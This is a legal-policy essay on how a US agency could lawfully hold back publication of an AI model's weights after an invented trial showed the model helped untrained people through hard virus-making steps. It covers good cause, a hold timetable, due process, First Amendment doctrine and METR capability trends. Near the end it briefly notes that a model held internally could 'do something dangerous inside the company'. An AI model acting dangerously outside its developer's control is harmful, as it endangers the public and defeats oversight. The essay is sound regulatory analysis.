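Congress passes the law in January. In March the agency proposes a hold procedure and opens a 60-day comment period. Meanwhile, a developer has let outside testers try its next model. The testers run a trial in which people with no laboratory training attempt the hardest steps in making a virus, using a harmless one. Of the 40 people who can consult the model, 18 succeed, compared with three of the 40 who have only ordinary internet access.

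The agency gets these results on 2 April. The developer has already announced that it will publish the model's weights on 20 April. On 10 April the agency issues a narrower version of its proposal as an interim final rule, and two days later it uses the rule to order the developer to wait.

The order covers only the weights. The developer may sell access to the model over the internet if it uses filters to block help with dangerous viruses. This resembles a partial clinical hold, and it puts the restriction where a mistake would be permanent. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of published weights. For that reason, a hold that began on 21 April would do almost nothing.

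### The interim rule and good cause

The agency needs good cause because its interim rule binds developers before the comment period ends. The developer would probably cite *Tennessee Gas*, in which the regulator lost because it had only predicted a rush to build. The AI agency's evidence is an announced publication date and a trial showing what people could do with the weights once they are published.

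The agency also acted eight days after it received the results. It had begun ordinary rulemaking before it knew of this danger, so the developer would struggle to argue that the agency created its own emergency. The developer would have a stronger argument that the agency could have asked for comments on the interim version during those eight days. The agency could reply that comments on the full proposal had been arriving since March and that it read them before it acted. That reply would probably be sufficient, but an agency that had ignored the comments would have a much weaker defense.

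The emergency concerns biological weapons, so it doesn't justify skipping public comment on holds for hacking or other dangers. The agency should leave those holds to the final rule. It should also make the interim rule expire after a year, because agencies often fail to replace interim rules with final ones. The planned publication on 20 April supports a separate good-cause finding for skipping the 30-day wait before the rule takes effect.

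Congress could prevent this dispute by waiving the requirement. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) recommend that Congress exempt AI approval rules from both notice and comment and White House review, arguing that the usual process is too slow for AI. But comments could catch expensive mistakes. For instance, a cloud company might point out that a carelessly worded ban on sharing weights would stop developers from running hosted services on its computers, because they copy the weights there to do so.

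The agency could also skip the interim rule and issue the order directly under the statute, since orders don't need good cause. That would be faster, but developers would have no warning of what evidence could justify a hold or how they could respond. A careful agency would issue the rule and cite both the rule and the statute in its order, so that the hold might survive if a court struck down the rule.

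### The order, day by day

| Day | What happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (12 April) | An official signs a finding based on the trial, and the agency notifies the developer by phone and email. The hold starts | There is no hold |
| 2 | The agency sends written reasons, its test methods and results, and the changes that would end the hold | The hold ends |
| 10 | The developer replies, with its own tests if it has any | The agency decides without a reply |
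| 14 | An official who took no part in the finding hears both sides | The hold ends |
| 17 | That official lifts or confirms the hold and gives reasons | The hold ends |
| 20 | If the official has confirmed the hold, the agency asks the court to approve it | The hold ends |
| 35 | The court rules | The hold still ends on day 45 |
| 45 (27 May) | The hold expires unless the agency has renewed it | |
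| 75 (26 June) | A renewed hold expires. The agency can renew only once, on new facts and with the court's approval | |

If the developer replies before day 10, the agency and the court must also act sooner. A missed deadline usually ends the hold, whereas a clinical hold continues if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) answers late.

FDA staff normally try to settle a problem with the sponsor before they order a hold. An AI developer that received the same warning could publish its model's weights within the hour, so the AI agency should discuss the problem first only if the developer promises in writing to delay the release. Otherwise the hold has to take effect when the agency first phones the developer.

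A 45-day hold might not be long enough to test a model properly. The invented trial finished before the hold began, but an agency that first saw the model on day 0 would have to recruit volunteers, run the trial and analyse the results before the hold ended. AI can't yet take over the hardest part of this work, which is designing the evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

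Congress could allow longer holds, but the agency would then have less reason to hurry. Vanda's drug, whose hold had no fixed limit, stayed on hold for years. Giving testers earlier access to models would be better, because the agency could then spend the 45 days checking a result instead of looking for one. Some tests will still be inconclusive on the last day, and the developer could then publish weights that later prove dangerous. This is the most serious drawback of a fixed limit.

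To renew the hold, the agency would need facts it didn't have on day 0. A second trial in which people got around the developer's new safeguards would qualify. If courts applied the reasoning of *SEC v. Sloan*, a longer analysis of the first trial would not qualify, and neither would the agency's testers needing more time.

Officials could also use a hold to punish a company they disliked. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled for Anthropic against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his department. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, sees the case as a warning about officials who make flimsy claims of a security threat and attack a company on social media. The invented order requires better evidence. A hostile official could not easily arrange for 18 of 40 volunteers to succeed, and a second official and a judge would examine the trial.

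The official might still choose whose model to test. Mark and Scher discuss *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), in which a village refused to connect a homeowner to its water supply unless she gave it a 33-foot easement, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her to claim unequal treatment even though the village had not singled out a wider group to which she belonged. An agency that held one developer's model and ignored a rival's equally dangerous one could face the same claim, so it should record why it tested one before the other.

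### Due process

The developer must first show that it has an interest that the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university didn't renew it, because nothing entitled him to a second year. Mark and Scher suggest that the government use release licences that lapse unless renewed, so that developers don't acquire a permanent entitlement. But in the invented case, the developer doesn't need a licence and may lawfully publish its finished product until the agency intervenes, so a court would probably find that it has a protected interest.

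The developer would then argue that the agency should have given it a hearing before the hold began. It could cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971), about a Georgia law that suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security for the damage. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to consider whether the driver might be at fault. The agency could cite *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), which let officials seize diseased food without a prior hearing. The model's weights are more like the food than the licences, because the developer could publish them during the hearing.

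The developer can keep selling hosted access, which would help the agency under the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Outside testers ran the trial, which provides some of the independent assurance that the grand jury's charge gave in *FDIC v. Mallen*. The developer gets a decision by day 17, when 28 days of the hold remain, so it has the prompt hearing that the trainer in *Barry v. Barchi* lacked.

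A court would probably uphold the order if the agency shared its evidence. The agency might want to keep the trial's laboratory methods secret, but the developer would object that it couldn't find a flaw in a test it hadn't seen. The agency could show the methods to a few of the developer's scientists under a secrecy agreement. These scientists already have the model, so they would learn little that they couldn't get from it.

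Even a lawful hold might cost the government money. Mark and Scher note that the Fifth Amendment may require the government to compensate a developer for its investment in a restricted model, but they leave the question open. The developer would have a weaker claim after a short hold on one form of release than after a permanent ban.

### Whether weights, code and answers are speech

The First Amendment rarely allows prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. This limit applies here only if the order restricts speech. The closest cases concern encryption software, which the government used to treat like a weapon under export rules.

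Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was protected speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It did not extend this protection to object code. The court later withdrew the opinion, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

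Mark and Scher apply these cases to different parts of an AI model:

- **Training algorithms** are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them.
- **Weights** probably aren't. Nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine, much as object code does.
- **Answers** are probably protected as the speech of the person using the model, partly because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech. The model itself probably has no such rights.

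The invented order restricts weights, so on this view it might not raise a First Amendment problem. The comparison with object code is sensible, but a judge could reject it because researchers download weights to study them and people use them to produce text. A ban on selling printing presses would raise a First Amendment problem even though a press contains no words. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's answers are speech.

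Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is the safer course, and it adds little work for the agency because due process already requires much of the same procedure.

If weights are speech, a court would ask whether the hold depends on their content. The government can fairly easily regulate the time, place and manner of speech if it ignores the message, but to restrict speech for what it says, it must show a compelling interest and tailor the restriction narrowly to that interest. The agency would argue that it is restricting a dangerous ability rather than a message. The developer would answer that the trial measured how well the model explains virology. Mark and Scher accept that a court might side with the developer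 on this point, and the agency should prepare for that.

The agency's best precedent would then be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even when it applied to people who wanted to teach the groups to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States, so the decision would help an agency that feared a future attack. But the case concerned support for known terrorists, and most of the people a developer helps by publishing weights are not terrorists.

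A restriction can also fail because it covers too little. A laboratory abroad might publish equally capable weights from its own servers. If it has no offices, customers or suppliers in the United States, the agency has almost no way to stop it. The developer would say that this makes the hold pointless. The agency could reply that it may stop one dangerous model even if it can't stop them all, citing *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that narrow tailoring doesn't have to be perfect. This reply works only while nobody else has published an equivalent model.

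The order should not cover the developer's research papers. Stopping a paper on training methods would be much closer to the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They found one rare government success, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge blocked an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

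### What *Freedman* requires

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, refused to submit the film *Revenge at Daybreak* to Maryland's censors. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland* calls the film "unobjectionable", so he was testing the procedure itself. The state convicted him, but in 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and required the censor to prove that a film is unprotected. Before a court rules, the government may restrain the film only to preserve the status quo, and only for "the shortest period compatible with sound judicial procedure". The court must then give a prompt final decision.

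In Maryland, by contrast, the exhibitor had to start the lawsuit and persuade the judge, and couldn't show the film in the meantime, however long the case took, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Chicago's film ordinance, which allowed the city 50 to 57 days for its own process and didn't guarantee a prompt decision by a judge.

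The hypothetical timetable follows these cases. The agency finishes its own process on day 17 and goes to court by day 20, where it has to justify the hold. The judge should rule by day 35, but the hold ends on day 45 even without a ruling. A developer that published the weights on day 5 could face a penalty before any court had ruled, but *Freedman* allows a brief restraint of that kind.

The FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable. If weights are speech, its limits on reviewing provisional orders and its requirement that the developer start the lawsuit both look too much like Maryland's.

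*Freedman* would also make it harder for an AI agency to borrow FDA's power to impose a hold for insufficient information, because such a hold would make the developer prove that its speech was safe. Congress could instead require developers to hand over test results and fine those that refused, without treating the missing results as a reason to stop publication.

Mark and Scher argue that approval regulation, in which a developer needs permission to release a model, would probably satisfy the First Amendment. They compare it to licensing films rather than to banning a newspaper article. They would require clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A system that ignored the content of speech wouldn't need these safeguards, because the Supreme Court waived them for such systems in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002).

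Mark and Scher's argument is persuasive on procedure, but good procedure isn't enough. Maryland's censors could satisfy *Freedman* by promptly proving that a film was obscene, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. Mark and Scher acknowledge that instructions for a biological weapon would still be speech. An AI agency could therefore meet every deadline and still lose if it didn't persuade the judge that the danger justified restricting protected speech. It would have to make most of that case at trial.

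### One changed fact

Suppose the trial had a third group of 40 people, who used an older model whose weights anyone can already download, and 17 of them succeeded. The agency knows this but still imposes the hold, and it meets every deadline in the timetable.

The hold would almost certainly fail. An attacker can already get nearly the same help, so delaying the interim rule a few weeks for comments would do little harm, and the agency would lack good cause to skip them. The agency could also no longer show, as the statute requires, that releasing the new model would make an attack substantially easier. A court could set the order aside as arbitrary for the same reason. If weights are speech, the agency would also be restricting speech for almost no benefit. The fair hearing on day 14 wouldn't fix these problems.

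The agency might argue that the new model runs on cheaper computers or is easier for beginners to use. Either could be true, but the agency would have to test the claim. Its finding might be somewhat easier to defend under the FRONTIER Act, which does not excuse a model merely because people can get the same information from another AI model. That wording would not solve the First Amendment problem, however.

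A foreign laboratory could cause the same change during a hold. If it published an equally capable model on day 25, the reason for the hold would largely disappear. The interim rule should therefore require the agency to reconsider a hold whenever anyone releases a comparable model.

### How much AI progress fits into a hold

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the trend continues, the time horizon of the best models will grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) during a delay of *d* days.

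| Delay | Days | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 hold on Anthropic's models | 18 | 12% |
| First hold in the example | 45 | 33% |
| Median toxicity hold on a cancer drug | 74 | 59% |
| Hold in the example with its renewal | 75 | 60% |
| Ordinary rulemaking, review and comment only | 240 | 350% |

The last row uses the time limits that Mark and Scher list: up to 90 days for White House review of the proposal, 60 days for comments and up to 90 days for review of the final rule. Some reviews finish sooner, but the agency also has to draft the rule, answer comments and wait 30 or 60 days before the rule takes effect.

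The agency may need separate approval to collect information from developers. Mark and Scher say approval can take 208 days, but their total leaves out the White House's final 60-day review, which brings the stages they list to 268 days. Some of the approval process can happen alongside the rulemaking.

By the end of those 240 days, the best models would have time horizons about four and a half times as long as when the agency sent its proposal for review. A rule that named particular models or set a fixed test score could be out of date before it took effect. The agency should instead compare what people can do with a new model to what they can do with the tools already available, and update the tests as models improve.

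The same figures imply that a hold would hurt an AI developer more than it hurts most drug companies. A drug usually faces much the same competitors after 74 days on hold, but in 75 days rivals' newest models could be handling tasks 60% longer than when the hold began. This is a strong argument for a firm limit, because a hold of a year or more could leave the developer with a product few people still wanted.

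The 3.6-month estimate seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, time horizons would grow by between 29% and 37% in 45 days. The time horizons themselves were less certain than the doubling time.

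AI performance at work may be improving more slowly than METR's trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from that trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. If Naam is right, a 45-day hold would set the developer back less than the table suggests. METR's tests are also mostly about software, so the results don't measure how quickly models are getting better at helping someone make a virus.

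During the hold, the developer can keep using the model inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Newsroom America, METR thought that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. At that rate, a developer could make as much progress in a 75-day hold as it would in 150 days without AI. Thieves could also steal the weights during the hold, or the model could do something dangerous inside the company.

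Congress could also let the agency restrict internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would. But an order that stopped engineers from sharing algorithms would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment.

The evidence would be weaker too. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. An agency could show it to a judge in private, but explaining what it proved would be much harder than explaining a trial in which 18 people succeeded with the model and three succeeded without it.
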